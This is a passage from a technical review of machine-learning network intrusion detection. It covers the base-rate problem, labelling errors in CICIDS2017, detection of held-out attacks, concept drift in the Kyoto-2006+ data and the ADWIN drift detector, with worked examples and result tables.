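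Sommer and Paxson advised researchers using machine learning for intrusion detection to choose a narrow task, specify the threat, and find out why a detector works as well as how often. Choosing a narrow task is probably the best way to handle the variety of traffic. Yang and colleagues' one-class SVM, for instance, distinguished an idle smart fridge from one in use far better than it distinguished a personal computer's ordinary traffic from a denial-of-service attack. An idle fridge does only a few things, so its normal traffic is easier to sample and enclose within a boundary.

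Artificial examples can sometimes make up for a lack of real attack data. In *usfAD Based Effective Unknown Attack Detection Focused IDS Framework*, Uddin, Aryal and colleagues (2024) added random points, labelled as attacks, to the training data of a random forest. With three attack types left out of training and only the two most important features of NSL-KDD, an older benchmark, the added points raised recall from 32.0% to 58.9%. With the full set of features, they made almost no difference. Random points can cover a flat area fairly densely, but they are extremely sparse in a space with dozens of dimensions.

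The semantic gap is harder to close. A detector can show an analyst where to look by reporting the most unusual features of a flow, such as a large upload to an unfamiliar address, but it cannot determine whether somebody authorised the upload.

### The base-rate problem

When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it has good recall and a low false-alarm rate. On a network that carries a million flows a day, 100 of them malicious, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 90 true alarms and 10,000 false ones each day.

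| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious flows | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Normal flows | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are true, a precision of 0.9%. At five minutes per alarm, checking the day's alarms would take 841 hours, or about 105 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

Bayes' theorem gives the odds that an alarm is true:

odds = (malicious flows / normal flows) × (recall / false-alarm rate)

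The ratio of attacks to normal traffic is about 1 to 10,000, and the ratio of recall to the false-alarm rate is 90, so the odds that an alarm is a real attack are about 0.009. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 1.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%, because there would be about 100 false alarms and 90 true ones.

Axelsson made this argument in 1999 for a small installation with a couple of dozen users. Its computers recorded a million log entries a day, and Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten entries. Counting ten entries as one event leaves 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, there would be two true alarms and one false alarm a day. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms would be true. Axelsson expected the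 security officer to learn to ignore every alarm. The conclusion would change only if intrusions were far more common.

An operator doesn't have to act on every alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond. Repeated alarms can be much stronger evidence than a single one. If one computer in 10,000 is hostile and flows trigger alarms at the rates above, the chance that a computer is hostile is 0.9% after an alarm on one flow, 45% after alarms on two, and 99% after alarms on three. This calculation assumes that errors on different flows are independent. But if a new backup program triggers one false alarm, it will probably trigger hundreds, and counting them would make the analyst more confident that a harmless computer is hostile.

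### The ten-dataset comparison

Uddin and colleagues tested one-class detectors on ten public datasets, most of them network traffic. They proposed using usfAD, a relative of the isolation forest whose scores do not depend on the units of the features. In each of ten runs, they trained on the normal records from a random 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%. The table shows the average of the F1 scores for attacks and normal records on six datasets.

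| Dataset | One-class SVM | Isolation forest | LOF | Autoencoder | usfAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 72.2% | 90.2% | 87.5% | 91.5% | 95.9% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 69.6% | 56.4% | 80.6% | 55.9% | 81.8% |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 75.4% | 54.0% | 88.3% | 75.6% | 98.0% |
| ToN-IoT-Network | 67.5% | 46.2% | 98.0% | 42.6% | 99.4% |
| CIC-DoS2017 | 42.6% | 58.7% | 64.0% | 58.5% | 88.5% |
| XIIOTID | 68.0% | 67.1% | 75.9% | 81.8% | 93.3% |

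The one-class SVM probably did so badly because of its settings. Judging from the published accuracy, precision and recall, it flagged about half of the normal records in NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-DoS2017. Setting ν to 0.5 would produce that result, and 0.5 is the default in scikit-learn, a software library that Uddin and colleagues used. A lower ν would have caused far fewer false alarms, though it might have missed more attacks.

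The same calculation gives usfAD a false-alarm rate of between 2% and 4% on those three datasets. On a network with a million flows a day, that would mean 20,000 to 40,000 false alarms a day. The F1 scores look much better because attacks are common in most of the test data, making up 77% of records in CIC-DDoS2019.

Uddin and colleagues also compared usfAD with a random forest trained on fewer and fewer attack types. On UNSW-NB15, the forest's F1 for attacks was 96.2% when it trained on every type and 43.9% when seven were missing. usfAD, which trained on no attacks, scored 84.2%. On CIC-DDoS2019, the forest's F1 eventually fell to zero. Its accuracy was then 22.68%, the same as the share of normal records in the data, so it must have labelled everything as normal, probably because no attack examples remained in its training data. That result is therefore uninformative, and the UNSW-NB15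 result is better evidence that a one-class detector can outperform a classifier when most attacks are new.

### CICIDS2017 and its errors

Much of the evidence on unseen attacks comes from CICIDS2017, the Canadian dataset that Xu and Liu used. Its creators recorded five days of traffic on a test network while software agents imitated real users and a separate group of machines attacked it with common tools. A program called CICFlowMeter turned the recorded packets into 2,830,743 flows, which the creators sorted into one normal class and 14 attack classes.

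Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, found that CICFlowMeter often split one connection into several flows. Most of this traffic used TCP, in which a connection closes only after both sides have sent a packet with a "FIN" flag. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN packet and put the few remaining packets in a new flow. These leftover flows made up 25.9% of the dataset and had the same labels as the original connections, although they contained no attack activity of their own.

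The labels were also unreliable. The creators labelled flows by address and time, so a connection from an attacker to a victim counted as an attack even if the attacker never sent any data. Engelen and colleagues rebuilt the flows and relabelled those empty connections as "attempted" attacks. The table gives the number of flows in some classes before and after all their corrections.

| Class | Original flows | Corrected flows |
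|---|---|---|
| Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 1,742 |
| Bot | 1,956 | 738 |
| Password guessing on a website | 1,507 | 151 |
| Cross-site scripting (XSS) | 652 | 27 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 |
| Heartbleed | 11 | 11 |

These corrections affect how to read Xu and Liu's results, since they appear to have used the original version of the dataset, which matches theirs in size. Their one-class SVM flagged nearly all Slowhttptest flows, but many flows with that label were failed connections to a server that the attack had already brought down. The SVM's low score on Bot may be partly unfair, because the machine controlling the bots rejected about two in three of their connections, so most Bot flows contained no botnet activity to detect.

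Such errors can also raise scores. Engelen and colleagues found that a random forest trained on the original data recognised Bot traffic by packets that signal a rejected connection. It recognised many of the leftover fragments by details such as header length, which reflected the attack tools' settings rather than the harm the tools caused. The forest's overall accuracy was 99% both before and after the corrections, so that figure did not reveal the problem.

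In *Network Intrusion Detection*, Rosay, Cheval and colleagues (2022) found 34 wrongly calculated features in the published files. They also found flows labelled as normal that looked like port scans, but could not confirm that the labels were wrong. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports duplicated and misordered packets, and attacks without the correct label. In a one-class experiment, an attack labelled as normal teaches the detector to accept that attack, and counts as a false alarm if the detector flags it anyway.

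*Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) extended the audit to the 2018 successor of CICIDS2017. Several corrected versions of CICIDS2017 now exist, including LYCOS-IDS2017 from Rosay and colleagues, but results on them are not directly comparable with results on the original.

### CLAD and the value of old attacks

Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, used the LYCOS data to test a detector that trains on known attacks but models only normal traffic. Their method, CLAD, is a form of contrastive learning, which trains a neural network to place similar examples close together and different ones far apart. The network turns each flow into a direction on a sphere. The distance d between two flows is 0 if their directions are the same and 1 if they are opposite. For each normal flow, training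 minimises the sum of two averages:

average of d² over other normal flows + average of (1 − d)² over known attacks

The first average pulls normal flows together, and the second pushes attacks to the opposite side of the sphere. No term pulls attacks towards one another, so the network does not need to learn what they have in common. After training, a new flow's anomaly score depends on the angle between its direction and the average direction of normal traffic.

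Wilkie and colleagues split the flows in each class evenly between the training and test sets, except for two attack classes, SQL injection and Heartbleed, which they used only for testing. Heartbleed exploits a flaw in encryption software to make a server reveal part of its memory. They trained and tested each model 20 times. The table gives the average AUC and, in brackets, the false-alarm rate at which the model caught 95% of the attack's flows.

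| Detector | Trained on known attacks? | Heartbleed | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAD | yes | 99.6% (0.7%) | 99.8% (0.3%) |
| MLP classifier | yes | 7.2% (99.4%) | 99.6% (0.6%) |
| Siamese network | yes | 69.2% (32.6%) | 99.7% (0.7%) |
| One-class SVM | no | 99.3% (6.8%) | 74.5% (28.7%) |
| DAE-LR, an autoencoder | no | 99.98% (0.08%) | 77.8% (34.4%) |

The classifier detected SQL injection well but rated most Heartbleed flows as more normal than almost all normal traffic. Its training data included password guessing and cross-site scripting, which are also attacks on websites, and this probably helped it to recognise SQL injection. The training data contained nothing similar to Heartbleed. The one-class SVM did better on Heartbleed, which stood out from normal traffic, than on SQL injection, which looked much more like normal traffic.

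Training on old attacks can therefore help a model find new ones, but the benefit depends on how the model uses them. CLAD matched the classifier on SQL injection without failing on Heartbleed. The Siamese network, an earlier contrastive method that learns whether two flows belong to the same class, did much worse on Heartbleed. An autoencoder trained on no attacks did best on Heartbleed, so attack examples were unnecessary in that case. Zaro's comparison of classifiers with detectors trained only on normal traffic still suggests that old attacks help on average.

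CLAD's false-alarm rates are low for this field but still high for an operator. At 95% recall, its false-alarm rate averaged 0.53% over the two held-out attacks. In the example with a million flows a day, that would mean about 5,300 false alarms and 95 true ones, a precision of 1.8%. The one-class SVM's average rate of 17.7% would mean about 177,000 false alarms. For familiar attacks, CLAD's average rate was 0.025%, which would give a precision of 28%.

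In a separate test with two other attack classes held out, Wilkie and colleagues measured how far flows lay from the centre of normal traffic on the sphere, using a scale from 0 to 2. Normal flows averaged 0.004, known attacks 1.92, and the held-out attacks 0.043, much closer to normal traffic than to known attacks. CLAD could separate the held-out attacks from normal traffic because most normal flows were packed tightly together. A small change in normal traffic might therefore be enough to move it into the same range as those attacks.

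### What a held-out attack class can show

Leaving an attack class out of training can expose a serious weakness, as leaving out Heartbleed did for the MLP classifier. A high score is harder to interpret because it may depend on which class the researchers chose. If Wilkie and colleagues had left out only SQL injection, the classifier would have looked excellent and the one-class SVM poor, but leaving out only Heartbleed would have reversed the ranking.

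Both classes are also tiny. The smallest class in the LYCOS data has 11 flows, and Engelen and colleagues counted 11 Heartbleed and 12 SQL injection flows in the same recordings. A detector must catch all 11 flows to reach 95% recall, because catching ten gives only 91%. Even then, if the flows were independent, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 76%, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. They are probably not independent, because the same tool produced them on the same network. Repeating the training 20 times shows how much the results vary between runs, but it adds no new attacks.

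A held-out attack may share irrelevant details with the attacks used in training. The same few machines launched most of the attacks in CICIDS2017, and a model might recognise those machines' settings instead of the attacks. This would raise the scores of classifiers and CLAD. It could also help one-class detectors if the attacking machines' settings differed from those of the machines that produced normal traffic. Repeating the test on a different network would help rule this out, and Wilkie and colleagues list such tests as future work.

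The attacks in CICIDS2017 also differ from real zero-days. They were chosen from a 2016 report on the most common attacks and run with public tools and scripts, with no need to avoid detection. Someone with an exploit for an unpatched flaw has good reason to keep its traffic inconspicuous. The normal traffic in these tests is unusually easy for a detector to recognise, because a random split puts flows from the same hours and the same simulated users into both training and test data.

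Researchers can fix some of this by holding out each attack family in turn, reporting every result separately, and measuring recall at a false-alarm rate that operators could handle. To test a detector on real zero-days, an operator could store its alarms and the underlying traffic, wait until someone discloses a flaw, and check whether the detector had flagged any earlier attacks that exploited it. The results would cover only attacks that somebody eventually discovered, but the attackers would be real and the detector's designers could not have known about the flaw.

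## How traffic changes and why a fixed boundary fails

A deployed detector trains on earlier traffic and scores later traffic. Normal traffic drifts away from the training data as the network gains new users and software and as people's habits change, but the boundary stays fixed. Most of the experiments described so far could not measure the effect of this drift because they drew training and test traffic from the same few days.

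### What can change

Let x be a flow's features and y its label, normal or attack. Concept drift is a change over time in their joint distribution, P(x, y), which is the product of two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) describes how often each kind of flow occurs, and P(y | x) gives the chance that a flow with features x is an attack. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls a change in P(x) "virtual shift" and a change in P(y | x) "actual shift".

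P(x) changes when, for example, a company starts using an online backup service. Large uploads at night become common, but they are as harmless as before. P(y | x) changes when the same kind of flow becomes more or less likely to be an attack. Suppose staff use a remote-desktop program until June, when the company bans and removes it. A remote-desktop session in July has the same flow record as one in May but is much more likely to be an intruder's.

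For a one-class detector it is more useful to divide the traffic by label:

P(x) = P(normal) × P(x | normal) + P(attack) × P(x | attack)

Normality shift is a change in P(x | normal), the only distribution a one-class detector trains on. *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Normality Distribution Shift in Dynamic Graphs* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines it the same way for connections between people or accounts, as normal connections having different distributions at different times. Attack drift is a change in P(x | attack), such as attackers switching from Hulk's floods to Slowhttptest's slow requests.

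Changes also differ in speed and in whether they last. Han and colleagues studied logs from the control systems of a Chinese power grid and found a sudden change on one device, where services started in a different order after a system update. On another device the change was gradual and came from the number of users and their use of file transfer. Some changes recur, such as month-end backups and the fall in a university's traffic every summer. A detector that trains only on the latest few weeks may flag the old pattern when it returns. Other changes reverse. In login records that Han and colleagues examined, one account could log in to 45 destinations in the first week, 362 in the third and 42 in the fifth.

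### Does a change in P(x) alone do harm?

Han and colleagues state that virtual shift does not reduce a model's performance, so they concentrate on actual shift. Their claim is roughly right for a classifier. If it has learned correctly which flows are attacks, it will still label them correctly when some kinds of flow become more common. Its average error can still rise if traffic moves towards flows that it gets wrong.

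The claim fails for a one-class detector, whose boundary marks where normal flows lay in the training data. Training gives it no estimate of P(y | x). The company's new backups were never likely to be attacks, but the detector flags them because its training data contains hardly any similar flows. A change in P(x) is harmless to the detector only if the traffic stays inside the boundary, as when staff send less email and browse the web more.

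Han and colleagues' own definition of normality shift covers only normal data. The label is the same throughout such data, so only the distribution of the flows, P(x), can change. Their method, OWAD, compares the distribution of a detector's scores on old and new normal data. This comparison responds to changes in P(x), so the method doesn't depend on the claim.

### A boundary that stays while the mean moves

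Suppose a detector uses a single feature whose values in normal traffic follow N(0, 1), a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The detector raises an alarm for any value above 2.576 or below −2.576, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Now let the mean of normal traffic move to μ. If Φ(z) is the chance that a value from N(0, 1) is below z, the false-alarm rate becomes

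1 − Φ(2.576 − μ) + Φ(−2.576 − μ)

The false-alarm rate is 5.8% at μ = 1 and 28% at μ = 2. It rises slowly at first because the boundary lies in the thin tail of the distribution, then faster as the bulk of normal traffic reaches the boundary. On a network with a million normal flows a day, 28% would be about 280,000 false alarms a day. The rate rises even if there are no attacks. In that case, every value of x is normal before and after the move, so P(y | x) stays the same and only P(x) changes.

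If an attack's values follow N(3, 1), the same formula with μ = 3 shows that the detector catches 66% of attacks. If an operator notices the false alarms and correctly re-centres the boundary on 2, the detector will then flag values above 4.576 or below −0.576. The table includes the AUC, which uses a value's distance from the boundary's centre as its anomaly score.

| Mean of normal traffic | Centre of boundary | False alarms | Attacks caught | AUC |
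|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0% | 66% | 97% |
| 1 | 0 | 5.8% | 66% | 92% |
| 2 | 0 | 28% | 66% | 76% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0% | 5.8% | 64% |

The update brings false alarms back to 1%, but the detector now misses about 94% of attacks. Normal values now centre on 2 and attack values on 3, so the two distributions largely overlap. At the same false-alarm rate, the best possible rule on this feature, designed with full knowledge of the attack, would flag only values above 4.326 and catch just 9% of attacks. Before the move, the best such rule would have caught 75%.

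The update also lowers the AUC from 76% to 64%. The old centre at 0 happened to rank most attacks correctly because they lay further from it than normal traffic did. With the new centre, unusually low values also count as suspicious, although this attack rarely produces them.

Here the normality shift has also changed P(y | x). If 1% of flows are attacks, the chance that a flow with the value 3 is an attack falls from 48% before the move to 1.6% afterwards. An analyst who learned to trust alarms at that value would now be wrong nearly every time.

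Updating the boundary therefore fixes false alarms but doesn't separate the attack from normal traffic where the two overlap. Detecting the attack again would require another feature in which it still differs from normal traffic.

False alarms can also increase without any change in the mean of normal traffic. If the standard deviation in the example rises from 1 to 1.5 and the mean stays at 0, the false-alarm rate goes from 1% to 8.6%. Small changes in many features also add up. With one feature, moving the mean by half a standard deviation raises the rate to only 2%. A detector with 43 independent features might flag any flow whose total distance from the centre exceeds a threshold set for 1% false alarms. If the mean of every feature moves by half a standard deviation, that detector's false-alarm rate rises to about 12%.

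### Old scales and distant points

The detector rescales each feature using its average and standard deviation in the training traffic. These values stay fixed along with the boundary and can exaggerate later changes in the traffic.

Suppose a feature is 1 for flows that use the UDP protocol and 0 for all others. If 1% of training flows use UDP, the feature's standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0995. After rescaling, a UDP flow and an otherwise identical flow are about 10.05 units apart, so their squared distance is about 101. By comparison, 42 other rescaled features together add an average of 84 to the squared distance between two flows. If UDP later grows to 85% of traffic, rescaling based on the new traffic would reduce the 101 to 7.8, but the old detector still uses the original scale. It will probably flag many of the new UDP flows, even if they are ordinary in every other way.

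Refitting the scale without retraining the detector doesn't solve this, because the stored support vectors remain in the old units and a new flow identical to a training flow would no longer match it. Some systems instead scale each feature to between 0 and 1 and set anything above the training maximum to 1. If the largest upload in training was 200 megabytes, a new 300-megabyte backup and the theft of a 20-gigabyte database would both be recorded as 1.

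The Gaussian kernel causes a different problem. Similarity falls so quickly with distance that all remote points get almost the same score. In the earlier example with training points at 0 and 1, γ = 1 and ρ = 0.68394, no anomaly score can exceed 0.68394. A new point at 4 scores 0.68388, and one at 10 scores 0.68394. In ordinary computer arithmetic, every value above about 7 gets exactly the same score.

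Suppose normal traffic has moved to 4 and an attack produces values around 10. The detector flags both, and the operator wants to raise the threshold to silence the alarms at 4 while still catching the attack. The range of thresholds that would do this is only 0.00006 wide, so rounding the threshold to 0.684 would switch off every alarm. A detector that scored distance from the training data would give the two very different scores. An isolation forest has a similar weakness to the kernel's. It draws its random splits within the range of the training values, so it gives the same score to all values above the highest training value.

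### Ten years of traffic at Kyoto University

*AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark for measuring how detectors perform as traffic changes over time. It uses Kyoto-2006+, a dataset of about 806 million sessions from November 2006 to December 2015. The attack traffic comes from 348 honeypots at Kyoto University. A honeypot is a decoy computer that waits for attackers and opens no connections itself, so nearly all the traffic that reaches it counts as malicious. The normal traffic comes from a separate server on the same network.

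Dragoi and colleagues described each session by 14 features, such as its duration, the bytes in each direction, the type of service and the share of recent connections with certain errors. They trained on normal sessions from 2006 to 2010 and tested on three sets: other sessions from those years, sessions from 2011 to 2013, and sessions from 2014 and 2015. From each year they took a fixed number of normal sessions per month and enough attacks to keep that year's original ratio of attacks to normal sessions. To save computing time, they trained the one-class SVM on only 5% of the training set.

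The table gives the AUC of five detectors trained only on normal traffic and of XGBoost, a classifier also trained on labelled attacks.

| Model | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 76.9% | 71.4% | 49.6% |
| Isolation forest | 86.1% | 75.3% | 27.2% |
| LOF | 91.5% | 79.3% | 35.0% |
| Deep SVDD | 92.7% | 87.0% | 34.5% |
| Autoencoder | 81.0% | 44.1% | 20.0% |
| XGBoost | 99.8% | 98.6% | 38.7% |

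All six models got worse with each step away from the training years. Deep SVDD would have looked like a good choice in a test on traffic from the training period, but in 2014 and 2015 it ranked most attacks as less suspicious than normal traffic. XGBoost's performance fell only slightly in the middle period but also collapsed in the last, so the failure was not limited to one-class training.

The one-class SVM has the best score of the six in the last period, but at 49.6% it is no better than guessing. Its score may be partly due to how a Gaussian kernel handles distant points. If a model gives many late sessions nearly the same score, its ranking tends towards chance instead of reversing.

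### How AUC can fall below 50%

Random scores give an AUC of 50%, so an AUC of 27.2% means that the isolation forest's scores still partly separated attacks from normal sessions, but in reverse order. In about 73% of comparisons between an attack and a normal session, the normal session had the higher anomaly score.

This happens when normal traffic moves away from the training data and attacks move closer to it. In the one-feature example, suppose normal values move to around 2 and a new kind of attack produces values around 1. A detector still centred on 0 then scores the attack lower than normal traffic in most comparisons, and its AUC is 25%.

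Dragoi and colleagues found the same pattern in the Kyoto traffic. They measured how much one year's sessions would have to change to match another's, using all the features together. Normal sessions from 2014 and 2015 were far from those of the training years, while attacks from those two years were close to the training years' normal sessions.

Reversing the isolation forest's scores would have raised its AUC to about 73%. But an operator would have needed labelled attacks from 2014 to know that the ranking had reversed, and reversing the scores in 2013 would have ruined the detector.

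### A sudden break in 2014

Results for single years show a less steady decline than the averages for each period. Dragoi and colleagues also trained BERT, a small language model that learned to fill in hidden features of normal sessions, and tested it on the full data for each year. Its AUC stayed between 82% and 91% from 2006 to 2013 and was highest in 2011, after the training period had ended. Most of this model's decline came between 2013 and 2014, when its AUC fell from 87% to 24%. In 2015 it was 39%.

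The traffic itself changed at the same point. Dragoi and colleagues report that DNS, the service that looks up internet addresses, rose from 4% of traffic in 2013 to 37% in 2014. Han and colleagues found that UDP, which carries most DNS lookups, made up about 1% of flows from 2006 to 2010, less than 0.2% from 2011 to 2013 and over 85% in 2014 and 2015. The figures probably differ because Han and colleagues looked only at normal traffic. A detector trained before 2011 had very few examples of the UDP traffic that later became routine.

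Han and colleagues also identified a sharp change in 2011. For example, one alert code from the university's intrusion detection system was absent up to 2010, appeared in about 15% of flows in 2011 and was gone by 2014. Tada, Kobayashi and colleagues (2017), in *Generating Kyoto 2016 Dataset for NIDS evaluation*, report that the university had switched to another company's intrusion detection system in 2010. The new system may therefore account for some of the apparent change in behaviour.

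There was also at least one break inside the training period. Tada and colleagues trained on two months of data at a time and tested on the following two. Four classifiers all had their highest false-alarm rate on May and June 2008, after training on March and April. The rate for a random forest rose from 1.5% in the previous test to 36.0%, then returned to 1.5% in the next test, once the forest had trained on May and June. A good average score for 2006 to 2010 can therefore hide months in which a detector trained on slightly earlier traffic would have been unusable.

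More recent training data did not always help. When Dragoi and colleagues trained BERT on traffic from 2006 and 2007, its AUC was 95.9% on 2012 traffic and 28.6% on 2014 traffic. After they added data from the next three years, these fell to 86.6% and 21.2%. When each year's new model was also trained to match the previous model's predictions, the average AUC over 2011 to 2015 rose by about three percentage points, but the AUC for 2014 was still only 23.1%. None of these training sets contained traffic from after the break.

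### Effects of preparing the features

Part of the decline came from how Dragoi and colleagues prepared the data. BERT needs a fixed vocabulary, so they sorted durations and byte counts into 233 bins, with wider bins for larger values. They used the same bins for every model to keep the comparison fair, then repeated some tests with the original numbers.

| Model | Features | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
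|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | original numbers | 81.9% | 71.2% | 51.0% |
| Isolation forest | original numbers | 94.4% | 95.1% | 32.8% |
| Autoencoder | original numbers | 89.6% | 86.8% | 30.8% |

With the original numbers, the isolation forest lost nothing between the first two periods, and the autoencoder lost three points instead of 37. Much of the apparent ageing up to 2013 was therefore a side effect of the bins. Dragoi and colleagues suggest that later sessions more often fell into bins that were rare in training, which made the models' predictions less certain. The fall in 2014 appears with both the binned and the original numbers, although two simpler statistical detectors, ECOD and COPOD, stayed at about 60% on the original numbers.

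### Limits of the honeypot data

The normal traffic in the Kyoto data comes from one server that handled email and DNS for a single domain, plus the connections used to manage it. A change in how that server worked could alter most of the "normal" class at once. On an ordinary network with thousands of computers, a new configuration on one machine would have much less effect. Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025), in *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, note that the dataset's creators do not explain its shifts, so it is hard to tell whether other networks go through anything like the 2014 break.

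Dragoi and colleagues report that attacks make up 89.5% of the data. Tada and colleagues' counts for the same dates give 80%, with 160.9 million normal sessions out of 806.1 million. On most networks, attacks are a tiny minority. The high share of attacks in this data doesn't distort AUC, but it can make a detector look far too good on measures based on precision. One such measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which for random guessing roughly equals the share of attacks. In the 2014–2015 test, the one-class SVM scored 87.3% on this measure while ranking sessions no better than chance.

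Many of the attack labels are also wrong. Tada and colleagues examined the addresses in Japan that sent the most supposedly malicious traffic and found about 70 million sessions from Kyoto University's own addresses, or about 11% of all sessions labelled as attacks. They attribute most of the "attacks" from Japan to badly configured network equipment.

The decline also does not measure normality shift alone, because both normal traffic and attacks changed between the training period and 2014, and a change in either can lower AUC. The benchmark is good evidence that testing on data from the training period can badly overstate later performance, but weaker evidence about how fast a detector's performance would decline on a company's network.

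Tada and colleagues' one-class SVM was too inaccurate for practical use even before years of drift. They trained it on 10,000 normal sessions and 100 attacks, then tested it on the next two months of traffic. On average it detected less than 80% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate close to 20%, the highest they allowed when choosing its settings.

### Newer tests of normality shift

In 2025, Mousavipour and colleagues used the Kyoto data to evaluate a model that learns from labelled attacks as well as normal traffic. They trained it on data from 2007, adapted it on data from 2011 and tested it on each year from 2011 to 2014. Across their datasets, its F1 was up to 11.7% higher than OWAD's. These results are for adapted models, so they do not show how a fixed one-class boundary would have performed.

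Because the Kyoto shifts are unexplained, the researchers added a test in which they trained on CICIDS2017 and moved to CICDDoS2019, recorded two years later. The later dataset has so few normal flows that they generated synthetic ones. Of the resulting 1,270,155 normal flows, 1,245,236 (98%) were synthetic. They judged from visual comparisons that the synthetic flows matched the originals, but the test still covers only the kinds of normal behaviour found in about 25,000 real flows.

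Xu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which they changed normal behaviour themselves instead of relying on changes already in the data. They used records of messages between students, replies on a news site and trust ratings between bitcoin traders. At each time step they added random noise, at one of five strengths, to the features of every person or account, and inserted artificial anomalies. Their own method, which realigns normal data at each step, remained fairly stable. A version without the realignment was less accurate and less stable, especially on two of the four datasets, though it kept some of its accuracy even under strong shifts. This supports the view that normality shift itself harms detection, but random noise and artificial connections are poor substitutes for real software updates and intruders.

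*When Normality Shifts* (2026) simulates a shift in normal traffic using data without dates. It clusters the normal examples in each dataset and arranges them so that the test set includes normal examples unlike those used in training. This resembles a new activity appearing suddenly. The method cannot reproduce gradual change, or attacks and normal traffic changing together.

Most of these studies report AUC, which does not measure whether an old threshold still works. *RankShift* (2026) fitted a detector to the first half of the logs from the Thunderbird supercomputer and tested it on the second half. The AUC was 98.3%, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, the detector caught only 21.3% of anomalies. It caught 52.7% with a 10% limit and 2.4% with a 1% limit.

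### When drift does little harm

A one-class detector has an advantage when only the attacks change. Its training depends only on P(x | normal), so a new attack tool changes neither the boundary nor the false-alarm rate. Attacks change a great deal. Tada and colleagues counted 14.1 million malicious sessions at Kyoto in August 2010, 1.7 million in September 2012, and 17.8 million on a single day in March 2015, nearly all of that day's from one address. The data also include attacks on flaws that became known only in 2014 and 2015. None of these changes would have required retraining a one-class detector.

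Such changes can make a classifier miss most attacks. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* trained a classifier on the Monday to Thursday traffic in CICIDS2017, froze it and replayed Friday's 703,000 flows in order. Each day of that dataset has different types of attack. The AUC was still 84% and 86% with two of the three feature sets, but across all three the classifier caught only 8% to 18% of attacks at its old threshold. It had learned to give high scores to the earlier attacks, and most of Friday's attacks scored lower. A one-class detector's threshold comes from normal traffic, so it doesn't depend on how earlier attacks scored.

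Han and colleagues go further and call anomaly detection "immune" to drift in attacks. Such drift doesn't make the boundary wrong, but it can change the detection rate. If the attack in the one-feature example moves from around 3 to around 1 while normal traffic stays at 0, the false-alarm rate is still 1%, but the share of attacks caught falls from 66% to 5.8%. Han and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that performance depends on which anomalies the model has to detect.

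Some systems also change very little. Dragoi and colleagues found no clear sign of drift in several collections of system logs they examined before choosing the Kyoto data. One of the power-grid devices that Han and colleagues monitored produced 14 false alarms in the first week and 25 in the ninth.

However, even subtle changes in normal traffic can cause a sharp rise in false alarms once a detector is in use, as Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*. For example, if a new program accounts for 3% of normal flows and a detector flags every one, those flows alone produce a 3% false-alarm rate, three times a 1% target. How long a boundary lasts depends on how far normal traffic shifts relative to the margin the boundary leaves around it. A tight boundary, such as one set to catch attacks that closely resemble normal traffic, leaves the least margin.

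## Detecting that traffic has changed

A drift detector is a statistical test for whether recent data or errors differ from earlier ones, which helps an operator decide when to retrain an attack detector. Retraining rarely will lead to long periods of excess false alarms, while an operator who retrains every day may spend money on unnecessary labels and computing time when the network is stable.

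### Watching errors or watching data

Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, classify drift detectors by what they monitor. Learner-based detectors track a model's performance, usually its error rate. They do not react to changes that do the model no harm, but they need the true label of every event they count. Distribution-based detectors compare older data with newer data and need no labels. They can detect a change before performance suffers, but they raise more false alarms and may need a lot of data.

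A distribution-based detector can monitor each flow's features or a model's anomaly score for it. Neither requires labels, so both suit one-class detection, where labels are scarce. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) surveys drift detection without labels and describes this setting as particularly relevant to monitoring and anomaly detection.

### How ADWIN decides

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which spares the user from guessing how fast the data will change. It reads a stream of numbers between 0 and 1. To monitor errors, the operator feeds it a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each right one. After every new number, ADWIN takes these steps:

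1. It adds the number to a window of recent values.
2. It splits the window into an older and a newer part, trying many split points.
3. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold ε at any split, it drops the oldest values and tests again.

The window grows while the average is stable and shrinks soon after a change, and the shrinking is the drift signal. The threshold is

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

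Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of values in the two parts, n is their sum, and δ is a confidence setting. A smaller δ gives fewer false signals but requires a larger difference to detect a change.

With two halves of 1,000 events each and δ = 0.002, m is 500 and the logarithm is 15.2, so ε = √(15.2/1,000) ≈ 0.123. If the older half contains 20 errors, ADWIN detects drift only when the newer half contains at least 144.

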